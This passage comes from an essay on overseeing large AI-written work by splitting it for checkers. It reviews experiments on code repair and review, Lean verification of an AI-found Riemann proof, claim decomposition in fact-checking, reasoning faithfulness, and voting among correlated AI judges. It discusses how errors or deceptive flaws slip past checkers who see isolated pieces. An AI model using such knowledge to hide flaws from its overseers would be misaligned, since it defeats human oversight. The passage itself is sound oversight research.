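They collected these scores, along with people's comments on what had helped or hindered them, and put five pairs of better and worse divisions into GPT-4's prompts. GPT-4 then criticised its first attempt at a division, wrote several revisions, and picked the most promising one.

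With the resulting divisions, experts fully repaired 27 of the 30 programs, compared with 17 when they worked on the undivided programs. Non-experts repaired 19, compared with 9, which put them slightly ahead of the experts who worked without help. (The paper's "33.3% more problems" is a gain of 33.3 percentage points. The number of programs non-experts repaired more than doubled.) The divisions also cut the time non-experts took to reach programs that passed 68% of the tests from 40 minutes to 12.

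The gain came from the hard problems, which had taken non-experts more than 40 minutes. Dividing the program made little difference on problems that had taken them less than 25 minutes. This fits the idea of a complexity floor, although Tomašev and colleagues were considering the overhead of delegation, while Wen and colleagues measured how much effort repair took.

Where the programs were divided also mattered. Wen and colleagues tried a mechanical rule that turned every loop and every if-statement into a separate function. People did better with the learned divisions than with the mechanical ones. On one of the two problem collections, GPT-4 itself fully repaired 16.7% of programs after mechanical division, 18.3% with no division and 21.7% after learned division. The differences are small, but dividing at every loop and if-statement did not give the best results.

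Some of the learned divisions helped by making a gap visible. One program had separate functions for two special cases, and people who saw them side by side quickly noticed that a third was missing. In another, about opening and closing doors, the functions showed at a glance that the program treated each door independently, although the doors in the problem affected one another. So a good division can draw attention to an error between the pieces, at least if the reader knows what the whole is supposed to do.

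People were no good at predicting which divisions would help. Shown two divisions of the same program and asked to choose without repairing it, they picked the more useful one 49.5% of the time, the same as tossing a coin. GPT-4 managed 78.1% after seeing examples from the repair sessions. An overseer who splits work into whatever looks like a comfortable size may therefore be doing no better than chance, and would learn more by planting a few known errors and timing how long people take to find them.

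The main limitation is that every program in the experiment was faulty and the participants' job was to fix it, whereas an overseer usually doesn't know whether there is anything to find. Wen and colleagues also didn't test programs with subtle errors that people tend to overlook, which matter most for deception.

Di Biase and colleagues studied a situation closer to ordinary oversight in *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2019). They asked 28 developers and students to review a change to a Java game of about 3,000 lines. The change covered around 100 lines in seven files and did two unrelated things: it gave one of the enemies a new way of moving and tidied up a method that all the enemies shared. The researchers had planted three defects in it. Half of the participants received the change as one pull request, and the other half received it as two, one for each purpose.

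| Result for each group of 14 | One pull request | Two pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found, out of 42 | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Median review time | 13.9 minutes | 12.7 minutes | 0.66 |

Splitting the change did not help people find defects. It may have reduced false alarms, but the evidence for that is weak. The researchers did not correct for testing several outcomes at once, and a standard correction for the first three rows would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.017. In the screen recordings, people with separate pull requests spent more effort looking up the surrounding code before they commented, which may explain the drop. Splitting may also have slowed people down. After finding one defect, participants with two pull requests took a median of 375 seconds to find the next, compared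 with 222 seconds for the others. Only six people in each group found a second defect, though, so the difference could easily be chance. Di Biase and colleagues suspect that switching between pull requests caused the delay.

The two experiments don't really conflict. A 100-line change is small enough for one person to take in, so splitting it could improve little, as with the easy programming problems. Neither experiment looked for the best size by cutting the same work into two, four, eight and sixteen pieces and finding where results start to get worse. Choosing the piece size for a task as large as Bun's port is still mostly guesswork.

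### Formal proof as the limiting case

A formal proof takes splitting as far as it can go. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines it as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice a computer does the checking, because there may be many millions of pieces, and each is a single application of a rule, far too small to be worth a person's time.

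The drawback of small pieces disappears here because the machine also checks how they fit together. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove something about every whole number n and treats the cases n = 0 and n > 1 separately. Both arguments may be flawless, but the checker will reject the proof because nothing in it covers n = 1. Nobody checked whether the set was complete when GPT-5-mini produced ten questions about gardening, but in a proof the machine checks completeness like any other step.

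On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for formal proofs. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need 590 days to finish it. One independent checking program took about 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

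A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) They worked through four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days before the proof appeared, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena:

- Does the statement in Lean mean what mathematicians mean by it? Experts in number theory and in Lean had already vetted the statement, which was part of Mathlib.
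- Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported file.
- Does the code prove that statement, and not a similar one? Two independent tools compared the two and found an exact match.
- Is the proof valid? Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

Only the first question required people to understand any mathematics. They also didn't have to worry that the prover had changed the statement to suit the proof, because *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described Mathlib's formal version more than a year earlier. Nobody yet understood the proof itself, as KIberblick pointed out two days after the release in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026).

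A much shorter proof would help anyone who wants to know why the hypothesis is true. It would not reduce the reading for an overseer who only needs to know whether it is true, because that overseer has to read only the statement and its definitions, which would stay the same.

The overseer also has to trust the checker. Lean had a bug earlier in 2026 that could have let a false proof through, and the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, plans to make checking with independent programs routine. For the Riemann hypothesis, two of the checkers came with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a product of the company whose model had found the proof. Relying on those checks alone would be uncomfortable, but a hidden fault would also have had to get past checkers that other people wrote and ran.

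The mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that believing a theorem because Lean accepts it is still basically an appeal to authority. This objection is fair if the aim is to know for oneself why a theorem is true. But an overseer has to rely on some authority whenever the work is too large to read, and several independent programs that agree on every step are a much better authority than a summary by the agent that did the work.

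### What people still have to read

The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case, because experts had written and checked the statement in advance. Buzzard's post shows how easily a statement can go wrong. It gives this version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would do no harm, since nobody could prove the statement. It would be more dangerous to include a condition that no numbers can meet, because the statement would then be trivially true and Lean would accept a proof that had nothing to do with Fermat's theorem.

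Sometimes the statement alone is long. A recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. The company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of these definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeds. This is weak evidence for an overseer who suspects the prover, because the proof would also succeed if the definitions had made the theorem too easy.

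A simpler problem is that a proof can show less than a reader assumes. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only a label such as "checked in Lean" could easily have thought the main theorem had been checked.

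The same difficulty is greater in software, because most programs have no agreed statement of what they should do. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), from Anthropic and the company Theorem, reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes the method. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which check whether a program crashes when given large numbers of unusual inputs. Software converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a crash. The proofs total about 180 million lines, with roughly 33 lines for each machine instruction in one typical program. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of errors that the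 fuzz tests had missed.

That is far stronger evidence than passing any number of tests, but it is evidence only that the programs don't crash, and a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. Such a proof would not catch Bun's invented token flaw, because accepting an expired token is not a memory error. To rule the flaw out, somebody would have to think of that possibility and write a further specification, for example that the program never accepts a token after its expiry date.

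*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), from the formal-verification firm Runtime Verification, similarly argues that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to deciding what to prove and building a faithful model of the program. The firm sells this work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the examples from mathematics support it. Anthropic's team avoided part of the modelling problem by working on the compiled code itself, rather than a simplified version that might have left something out.

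Bun's port would be easier to verify than most software in one respect, because the old program could serve as the specification. A proof that the old and new programs behave alike on every input would expose the token flaw even if nobody had thought about tokens. But it would also guarantee that the new program kept all the old one's bugs. A person would still have to decide what "behave alike" means, including whether the new program may use more memory, finish tasks in a different order, or word its error messages differently.

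## How much context each checker is given

A checker who sees only one piece of the work can't adjust their verdict on it to fit the other pieces. If the reviewer of Bun's session file has already read in the author's summary that every deletion survived the translation, they will tend to read the code as if that were true. With only the code, they must work out what it does. Sumner kept the author's reasoning from the AI reviewers for a similar reason.

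But that reviewer also can't notice when two pieces contradict each other. In the invented token example, the session file contradicts the request file, but a reviewer who has only one of them can't see the assumptions in the other.

Context includes both facts a checker needs to answer correctly and hints about the answer somebody expects or wants. Isolating a checker removes both, so whether isolation helps depends on which matters more for the question.

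### Film reviews judged one step at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge a claim about a text they had not read. A staff member read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, which had to be clearly true or clearly false (with at least 90% confidence either way). They then built a small argument for the claim, with short quotations supporting each subclaim. A second person who had read the review rebutted each step using only quotations, of up to 200 characters in total.

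Each judge saw one step of the argument. Some saw a subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. At least four people judged each step, and the claim passed only if every step did. For comparison, some judges saw the main claim alone, and others saw it with a few quotations and no subclaims.

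| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| One step each of a longer argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

These figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the pass marks separately for each row after seeing the data. It looked for the marks that accepted the most true claims while keeping over 80% of the accepted claims true. With another plausible pass mark, the judges of the longer arguments would have accepted nine of the 25 false claims and rejected 12 of the 24 true ones.

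The judges caught some bad arguments. Nine of the arguments for false claims contained a step that roughly a quarter or more of its judges rated less than 25% likely to hold, compared with one of the arguments for true claims. The judges usually overlooked missing evidence, and this contributed to eight of the nine false claims they accepted. One of these was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics, its criticism of Chinese communism, its politically charged reception and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. None of them linked the excitement to the politics, and the judges didn't notice. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history.

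Ought explicitly asked a judge whether the subclaims, if true, would establish the claim, a question that is left out of most decompositions. People still got it wrong. The person writing the rebuttals had read the whole review but could answer only with quotations, which can't show that something is missing.

In other cases a quotation meant something different out of context. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which sounds like teenagers. The reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence for this was scattered through the review. If S is the false claim, q the quotation and t the full text, Ought describes the pattern as P(S | q) above 0.6 and P(S | q, t) below 0.1. A judge who sees only q can therefore reason well and still accept S.

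Isolation also made some true claims hard to support. One review describes a woman's bad encounters with a racist, a traffic jam and a stranger who spoils the plot of the novel she is holding. The paragraph as a whole suggests that the film is good, but no single sentence does. Ambiguous or indirect evidence like this contributed to six of the 12 rejections of true claims.

Ought proposed letting people write rebuttals in their own words, giving judges simpler steps and building larger trees, but had not tried any of these when it published the results. The experiment also had no group of ordinary judges who read the complete argument or review, so it can't show how many mistakes came from isolation and how many from the difficulty of the claims.

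### Ten minutes on someone else's program

Ought's earlier relay experiment, in autumn 2018, restricted time instead of access. A programmer worked on a mathematical programming problem for ten minutes and then handed the notes and code to someone who had never seen them. Each player could read everything earlier players had left. The problems came from Project Euler, a website that checks answers automatically, and would have taken a player working alone 20 to 90 minutes.

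The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, and a person working alone would probably have solved many more in that time. But the time was spread unevenly, 15 problems had five players or fewer, and most players had little practice at working this way. The organisers did not run a controlled comparison.

The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on one problem. They made good progress, but one wrong line of code survived to the end. Every later player could have read that line, but to see that it was wrong they needed to understand both the problem and the program, and ten minutes wasn't enough for that. One player sometimes spent the whole turn reading the notes. Players did better when a predecessor had left them a task that made sense by itself, such as writing a fast test for prime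 numbers.

Giving a checker access to all of the work doesn't help if they have no time to read it. A checker who has 15 minutes with the entire Bun codebase is in much the same position as one who has a single file, unless somebody points out which other file matters.

### Keeping the expected answer out

Ought's judges lost facts they needed, but an experiment on an AI model shows the benefit of losing a hint. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked how far an overseer can trust the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Reasoning is faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model actually reached the answer. The model was a relative of Claude 1.3, which is many generations old, so the numbers are out of date.

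The researchers compared three ways of getting the model to reason. In chain of thought, the model writes its reasoning step by step and then answers. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes subquestions and answers them one after another in the same context. In factored decomposition, it also writes subquestions, but a fresh copy of the model answers each one without being given the original question or the other subquestions. A final call to the model combines the answers. For example, "Was the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore?" is split into one question about when each band formed, and the copy answering about one band is not given the other question or the comparison.

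The researchers gave the model 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four test sets and tested the faithfulness of its reasoning in several ways. They cut the reasoning short to see how much of it the model needed to reach its usual answer. They planted a mistake in one step, let the model continue from there, and counted how often the final answer changed. They also added a remark in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and measured how much accuracy fell. The model never mentioned this suggestion in its reasoning, so the reasoning did not show the cause of any answer that followed it.

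| | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Dependence on the full reasoning (higher is better) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost to the user's wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The last two columns come closest to showing the effect of isolation, since both methods use subquestions but only factored decomposition answers them in separate contexts. The methods also differ in other ways, such as the number of calls to the model. With isolation, the wrong suggestion did about a third as much damage. With subquestions in a shared context, the model did worse on this test than with ordinary chain of thought. Isolation mattered less for the change after a planted mistake, because most of that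 gain had already appeared with subquestions in a shared context.

Isolation didn't remove the hint completely, because the model still saw it when writing the subquestions and when combining the answers. In another test, where every worked example in the prompt had the answer "A", the three methods hardly differed.

Factored decomposition was 3.8 percentage points less accurate than answering subquestions in a shared context. With the same kind of worked examples but no written reasoning, the model got 79.7% right, so factored decomposition kept only about a third of chain of thought's gain over that baseline. Radhakrishnan and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes wrote subquestions that nobody could answer without more context, and sometimes repeated them after they had failed.

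If a planted mistake changes the answer in these tests, the written steps influenced it, but other factors missing from those steps may have influenced it too. No person used the reasoning to look for errors, so the experiment doesn't show that overseers would catch more of them.

In *Researchy Questions*, Rosset, Chung and colleagues (2024) later tried both kinds of decomposition with GPT-4. They compared accuracy and quality but did not test faithfulness. On the same four test sets, direct answers were right 80.7% of the time on average, subquestions in a shared context 83.0%, and factored decomposition 77.6%. Isolation therefore reduced accuracy slightly more than it had in 2023, and left GPT-4 less accurate than when it answered directly. Most of the loss came from elementary science questions, where accuracy fell from 93% to 75%.

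Factored decomposition did best on broad questions that need long answers, such as how social media affects human interaction. On 1,000 of these, it scored 88.3 out of 100 for quality, compared with 82.7 for direct answers. GPT-4 was also the judge, and its scores may have favored broader answers. The result still makes sense, because the parts of a broad survey depend on each other less than the steps of a deduction do, so seeing only one part hinders a writer less.

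### Claims separated from their sentences

Automated fact-checking offers much more data on lost context. Many systems divide a text into "atomic" claims, search for evidence on each one, have a model decide whether the evidence supports it, and combine the results. Atomic claims have no fixed size. Gunjal and Durrett's *Molecular Facts* (2024) reports averages from 20.2 to 32.9 claims per biography, depending on the method.

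*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) examines cases where a system judged the whole text correctly but went wrong after splitting it into claims. Some claims contained "his" or "this event" without identifying the person or event. Others had lost an important detail, or the "because" or "but" that connected two statements. In some cases, the split repeated the same fact several times or changed its meaning.

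A claim can lose a qualifier when it is extracted and still look complete, so the checker has no reason to ask for more context. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example of a claim that John Smith supports government regulation, taken from a sentence about regulation in one particular field. A checker who finds Smith opposing regulation of AI or healthcare may call the claim false, although the original sentence was right.

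Hu and colleagues also measured how splitting affects accuracy. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the scores on supported and unsupported texts. Guessing would score 50%. The numbers in brackets are claims per text. AlignScore is the weakest of the three checking models, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, is the strongest. Newer models perform better than all three.

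| Texts and checking model | Whole text | VeriScore's split | WiCE's split | FActScore's split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims, AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% (2.6) | 56.3% (3.1) | 56.9% (3.9) |
| Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% (2.6) | 76.8% (3.1) | 71.1% (3.9) |
| Chatbot answers, MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% (5.1) | 58.8% (5.4) | 56.3% (8.7) |
| Chatbot answers, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% (5.1) | 64.4% (5.4) | 57.9% (8.7) |

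The finest split gave the worst result in every row but the first. Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Let A(k) be a model's accuracy on a text of complexity k, where the whole text has complexity kₒ and the average piece has the lower complexity k_d. Let e be the chance that a single search for evidence misleads the model, and E the combined chance of error from splitting the text and running many searches. Then

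gain from splitting = A(k_d)(1 − E) − A(kₒ)(1 − e)

As an invented example, suppose e is 3% and E is 10%. A weak model that goes from 60% on whole texts to 85% on pieces gains 18 points. A strong model that goes from 90% to 93% loses almost four. Hu and colleagues did not measure the errors separately, so the formula is more useful for explaining results than for predicting them. It also doesn't fit every result, since GPT-4o-mini gained two points from the coarsest split.

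They then cut the same texts into different numbers of pieces, which neither of the programming experiments had done. GPT-4o divided passages of one to nine sentences into two to nine claims. On single sentences, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) fell from 0.94 for the undivided sentence to 0.85 with nine claims. On nine-sentence passages, it rose from 0.62 to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. For every passage length, the system could reach its best score with no more claims than the passage had sentences.

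Better splitting recovers some of the loss. When a model redid its split after receiving a description of the errors, the balanced accuracy of FActScore's method on the chatbot answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0%. *VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers about veterinary medicine, found that splitting did little damage. A manual check of 120 splits found problems in 11, most of them minor, and correcting them changed the average score by 0.006. A careful split of ordinary text can therefore keep nearly all the meaning of each sentence, but a checker may also need to know how the sentences fit together.

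### True pieces that make a false whole

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes a short biography of Dick Hanley that a language model wrote. It says he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. A swimmer called Dick Hanley was born in 1936, and an American football figure of the same name died in 1970. Every fact in the biography is true of one of them, but a reader would think that a single man had lived to about 34. FActScore, a widely used measure of the percentage of atomic facts that a source supports, gives this biography 100%.

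Chiang and Lee changed the measure so that facts which a reader would attribute to one person must all be true of the same person. Human annotators applied both measures to 100 biographies from each of three older models. The average score fell from 94.8% to 78.4% for Llama-13b-chat and from 91.9% to 83.2% for Tulu, which put Tulu ahead. Llama copied more accurately from its sources, which raises scores on the original measure, but it was worse at keeping facts about different people separate.

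Names are only one way this can happen. Chiang and Lee also mention a sentence in which Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but the "because" is false, and splitting the sentence into atomic facts removes it. Their revised measure doesn't catch this error either.

A statement can also mislead through what it leaves out. *Beware of deception* (2023) cites a headline that electronic gadgets would be mandatory for India's census. The headline omitted that the government would supply them. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) studies news previews whose text and images are accurate but still give readers the wrong idea of the full story. In such cases, checking each claim more carefully doesn't help, because each claim is true.

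No one seems to have a general test for whether a claim has been split safely. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covered that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth. It adds that even a truth-preserving split might change what a reader would infer.

### Payments just under the limit

Accounting provides a simple example of a violation that no one checking single items could detect. Suppose a manager may approve payments of up to £10,000 alone, and anything larger needs a second signature. The manager owes one supplier £58,800 for a single job and breaks the rule by splitting the bill into six payments of £9,800. Each payment has an invoice, is below the limit and carries the signature of someone entitled to approve it. If six checkers each saw one payment, they would all approve what they saw, and be right about it.

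More skilful checkers would not help if each still saw only one payment. An honest manager might well make any one of these six payments, so a checker who passes every payment that could occur in honest accounts will pass all six. The rule "all must be true" then passes the whole set. A stricter checker could reject every payment of £9,800, but would also reject the honest ones.

The token flaw has the same structure. Either file could belong to a safe program if the other handled expired tokens, but the two together are unsafe.

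Keeping related items together helps. Suppose ten checkers divide 3,000 payments equally, and six of the payments went to the same supplier. If they divide the payments at random, the chance that one checker gets all six is about one in 100,000. If they sort the payments by supplier and give each supplier to one checker, one checker is certain to get all six, and the amount of reading is the same. But sorting by supplier separates payments that the same manager approved for different suppliers, so an overseer who also worries about managers needs a second sort.

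The checkers could also report more than a pass. If each one returned the supplier, date and amount, anyone could add up the payments to one supplier and find that they came to £58,800 in a week, which a list of 3,000 passes can't show.

### Restoring the facts without the hints

One simple remedy is to rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, by replacing "he" with a name and adding the missing date or place. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) points out that this counteracts the split, because the longer claim again contains several facts and the checker may not know which one to judge. The paper's method is to give the checker the short claim with its context and ask for a verdict on the claim only. For the session file, this would mean asking whether the file deletes expired tokens and attaching the request file for reference.

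Another remedy is to check the whole claim again at the end. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) had small open models split claims into who, what, when, where, why and how, and find evidence for each part. On one set of short claims, this cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma2-9B from 88.7% to 61.1%. When the model then compared the evidence with the full claim and revised its verdict, accuracy rose to 78.7%. Over the ten combinations of model and test set where splitting had lowered accuracy, this final check recovered 53.2% of the loss.

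The fixed list of questions caused much of the drop in scores. When Dey and Collomosse let the number of pieces vary with the claim, Gemma2-9B scored 93.3% on the same short claims, better than with no split. Another small model, Qwen3-4B, scored within a point of its no-split result on those claims, but on a set of more complicated claims it did worse with the flexible split (66.5%) than with the fixed one (71.1%).

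The split also improved the cited evidence, which accuracy doesn't measure. Dey and Collomosse used software to estimate how often the evidence cited for a "supported" verdict implied the claim. For Gemma2-9B on the short claims, the estimate was 49.7% without a split and 59.3% with the split and the second look. An overseer who intends to check the evidence might accept a somewhat less accurate system in return for better evidence.

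The context also has to be relevant to the piece being checked. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting a claim improved results only when each subclaim came with evidence chosen for it. Attaching the same evidence for the whole claim to every subclaim didn't help, and sometimes made results worse. This agrees with the relay experiment, in which players had all the information but couldn't find what they needed.

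*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* proposes that missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict from true to false or the reverse. An overseer can adapt this test to find out whether checkers are getting enough context, by taking a random sample of pieces that have passed, giving the checkers the neighbouring pieces, and counting how many verdicts change. The overseer should keep the first verdicts on record, because a change could also mean that the extra material contained a hint.

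A sample like this can't reveal information that the author left out of the work. Dey and Collomosse say their method doesn't solve that problem, and *RCMN* (2026) found a similar limit. Models that saw a message and some of its context could often tell how readers would take it and what the sender intended, but they were much less reliable at explaining how it misled, especially when it did so by leaving something out. To find such omissions, a checker needs a source that the work's author didn't select, such as the bank's record of payments or the old program's source code.

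## How the answers are combined, and how far one error spreads

Checkers make mistakes even when they have the right question and enough context. How much damage a mistake does depends on the aggregation rule.

Suppose an argument has 20 steps that must all be true, and a checker judges each step correctly 95% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all 20 verdicts are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A sound argument therefore has a 64% chance of being rejected, because one false objection is enough to reject it. To accept 90% of sound arguments of this length, the checker could misjudge only about one step in 190. Longer arguments are even more likely to be wrongly rejected. If 1,448 checkers each judged one of Bun's files correctly 99% of the time, they would raise about 14 false alarms on a flawless port, and the chance of raising none would be about one in two million.

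The rule seldom accepts a bad argument, but it also rejects many sound ones. If exactly one of the 20 steps is false, the argument passes only if the checker misses that step and raises no false objection to the other 19, which happens 1.9% of the time. If half of all arguments are sound, 95% of the accepted ones are sound, but so are 40% of the rejected ones. Ought's film-review experiment used this rule, and its judges accepted only 10 of 24 true claims in the longer arguments.

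Ignoring a single objection lets 74% of sound arguments pass, up from 36%, but it also lets 40% of arguments with one false step pass, up from 2%.

### Voting on every step

Asking several times about each step works better, as long as the mistakes are independent. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied this idea in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025 that newer models have surpassed. Its error rate was on the order of one in a thousand moves, so without correction it would have made roughly a thousand mistakes.

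For each move, fresh copies of the model received the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the new position. The system collected answers until one was k votes ahead of every other, and only then went on to the next move. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

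pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

The table applies this formula to the 20-step argument, with p = 0.95.

| Lead required (k) | Average votes per step | Chance that a step is right | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 95% | 36% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 99.7% | 95% |
| 3 | 3.3 | 99.99% | 99.7% |

To complete s steps without error with probability t, the system needs a lead of

k = ⌈ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p)⌉

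where the brackets mean rounding up. For the million moves, with p = 0.999 and t = 0.95, the formula gives 2.44, so k is 3. A task a thousand times longer would need a lead of only 4. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of 3, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

Voting works best with small pieces, because the votes have to match. If each copy of the model had to produce 10,000 moves at once, only about one attempt in 22,000 would be entirely correct, and the system would need a huge number of attempts before two agreed.

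Voting on each step also stops a mistake before later steps can build on it. Without such a check, agents tend to compound their errors. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that one wrong step makes the next step 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong.

The method works only if the task is split well in advance, the right answer to each step is more common than any wrong one, and the answers are exact enough to compare. Every prompt included the Hanoi strategy, and the researchers could measure the error rate beforehand because they knew the correct moves. An overseer who asks how relevant an experiment is to a new AI system has no known correct answers to check against, and two thoughtful replies will seldom match word for word.

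The mistakes also have to be reasonably independent, and even in this puzzle they weren't entirely. One move took 18 rounds of voting. In the published examples of wrong answers for that move, the model misread which disk was on top of a peg and chose the same illegal move, but recorded the resulting position in two different ways. This split the wrong votes between two candidates, which probably helped the right answer win.

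Meyerson and colleagues reduced shared mistakes by discarding answers that were very long or badly formatted, since the model's reasoning had often gone wrong in these. Before this filtering, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than would be expected if their errors were independent.

### Steps that are hard for every voter

Voting did much worse on a puzzle with a few difficult moves. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested it on Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of n pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. With n = 11, the solution takes 143 moves. OpenAI's o4-mini, another model from 2025, solved 14% of these puzzles when it answered each step once and 76% with voting. With n = 12, which takes 168 moves, the figures were 0% and 16%.

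The model made almost no mistakes on most moves, but was wrong more than half the time on a few. Extra votes make errors on those moves more likely. If each voter is right 40% of the time and all the wrong votes agree, the right answer wins 40% of the time when an answer needs a lead of one vote to win, 23% when it needs a lead of three, and under 2% when it needs a lead of ten. The average error rate can be very low even when a few moves usually fail, and under "all must be true" one such move is enough to make the combined result wrong.

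Pushkin and Abbé got better results by giving the model more context when the first votes on a move disagreed. The model then worked out the next eight moves from the current position and the one before it, and the system took its votes from those longer attempts. This solved 56% of the puzzles with n = 12 and 76% with n = 13. But if the first votes all agreed on a wrong move, the system accepted it without making the longer attempts.

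### When the judges share a blind spot

An invented example shows how much shared mistakes matter. Suppose each judge is wrong in 10% of cases. Their mistakes could all be independent, or every judge could get the same 5% of cases wrong and make their remaining mistakes independently.

| Judges | Majority wrong, independent mistakes | Majority wrong, 5% of cases fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
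| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 5.0% |

No number of extra judges can bring the last column below 5%. Even when all nine judges agree in the second version, they are wrong 8% of the time.

Real AI judges behave more like the second version. A common way to express this is the effective number of votes,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. They had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the majority label counted as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number with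 the same correlation would be worth only 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, the best single judge 71.8%, and independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items.

People often disagreed about these items, so some of the "errors" may be defensible. Even where at least 80% of people agreed, though, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8. This supports Bowkis and colleagues' suspicion that AI outputs may be more correlated than human ones.

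More accurate judges may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that more accurate ones were more likely to give the same wrong answer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same pattern in newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were worth only 1.4 independent ones. Using models from different companies didn't help much, because their errors were about as correlated as those of three of Google's Gemini models.

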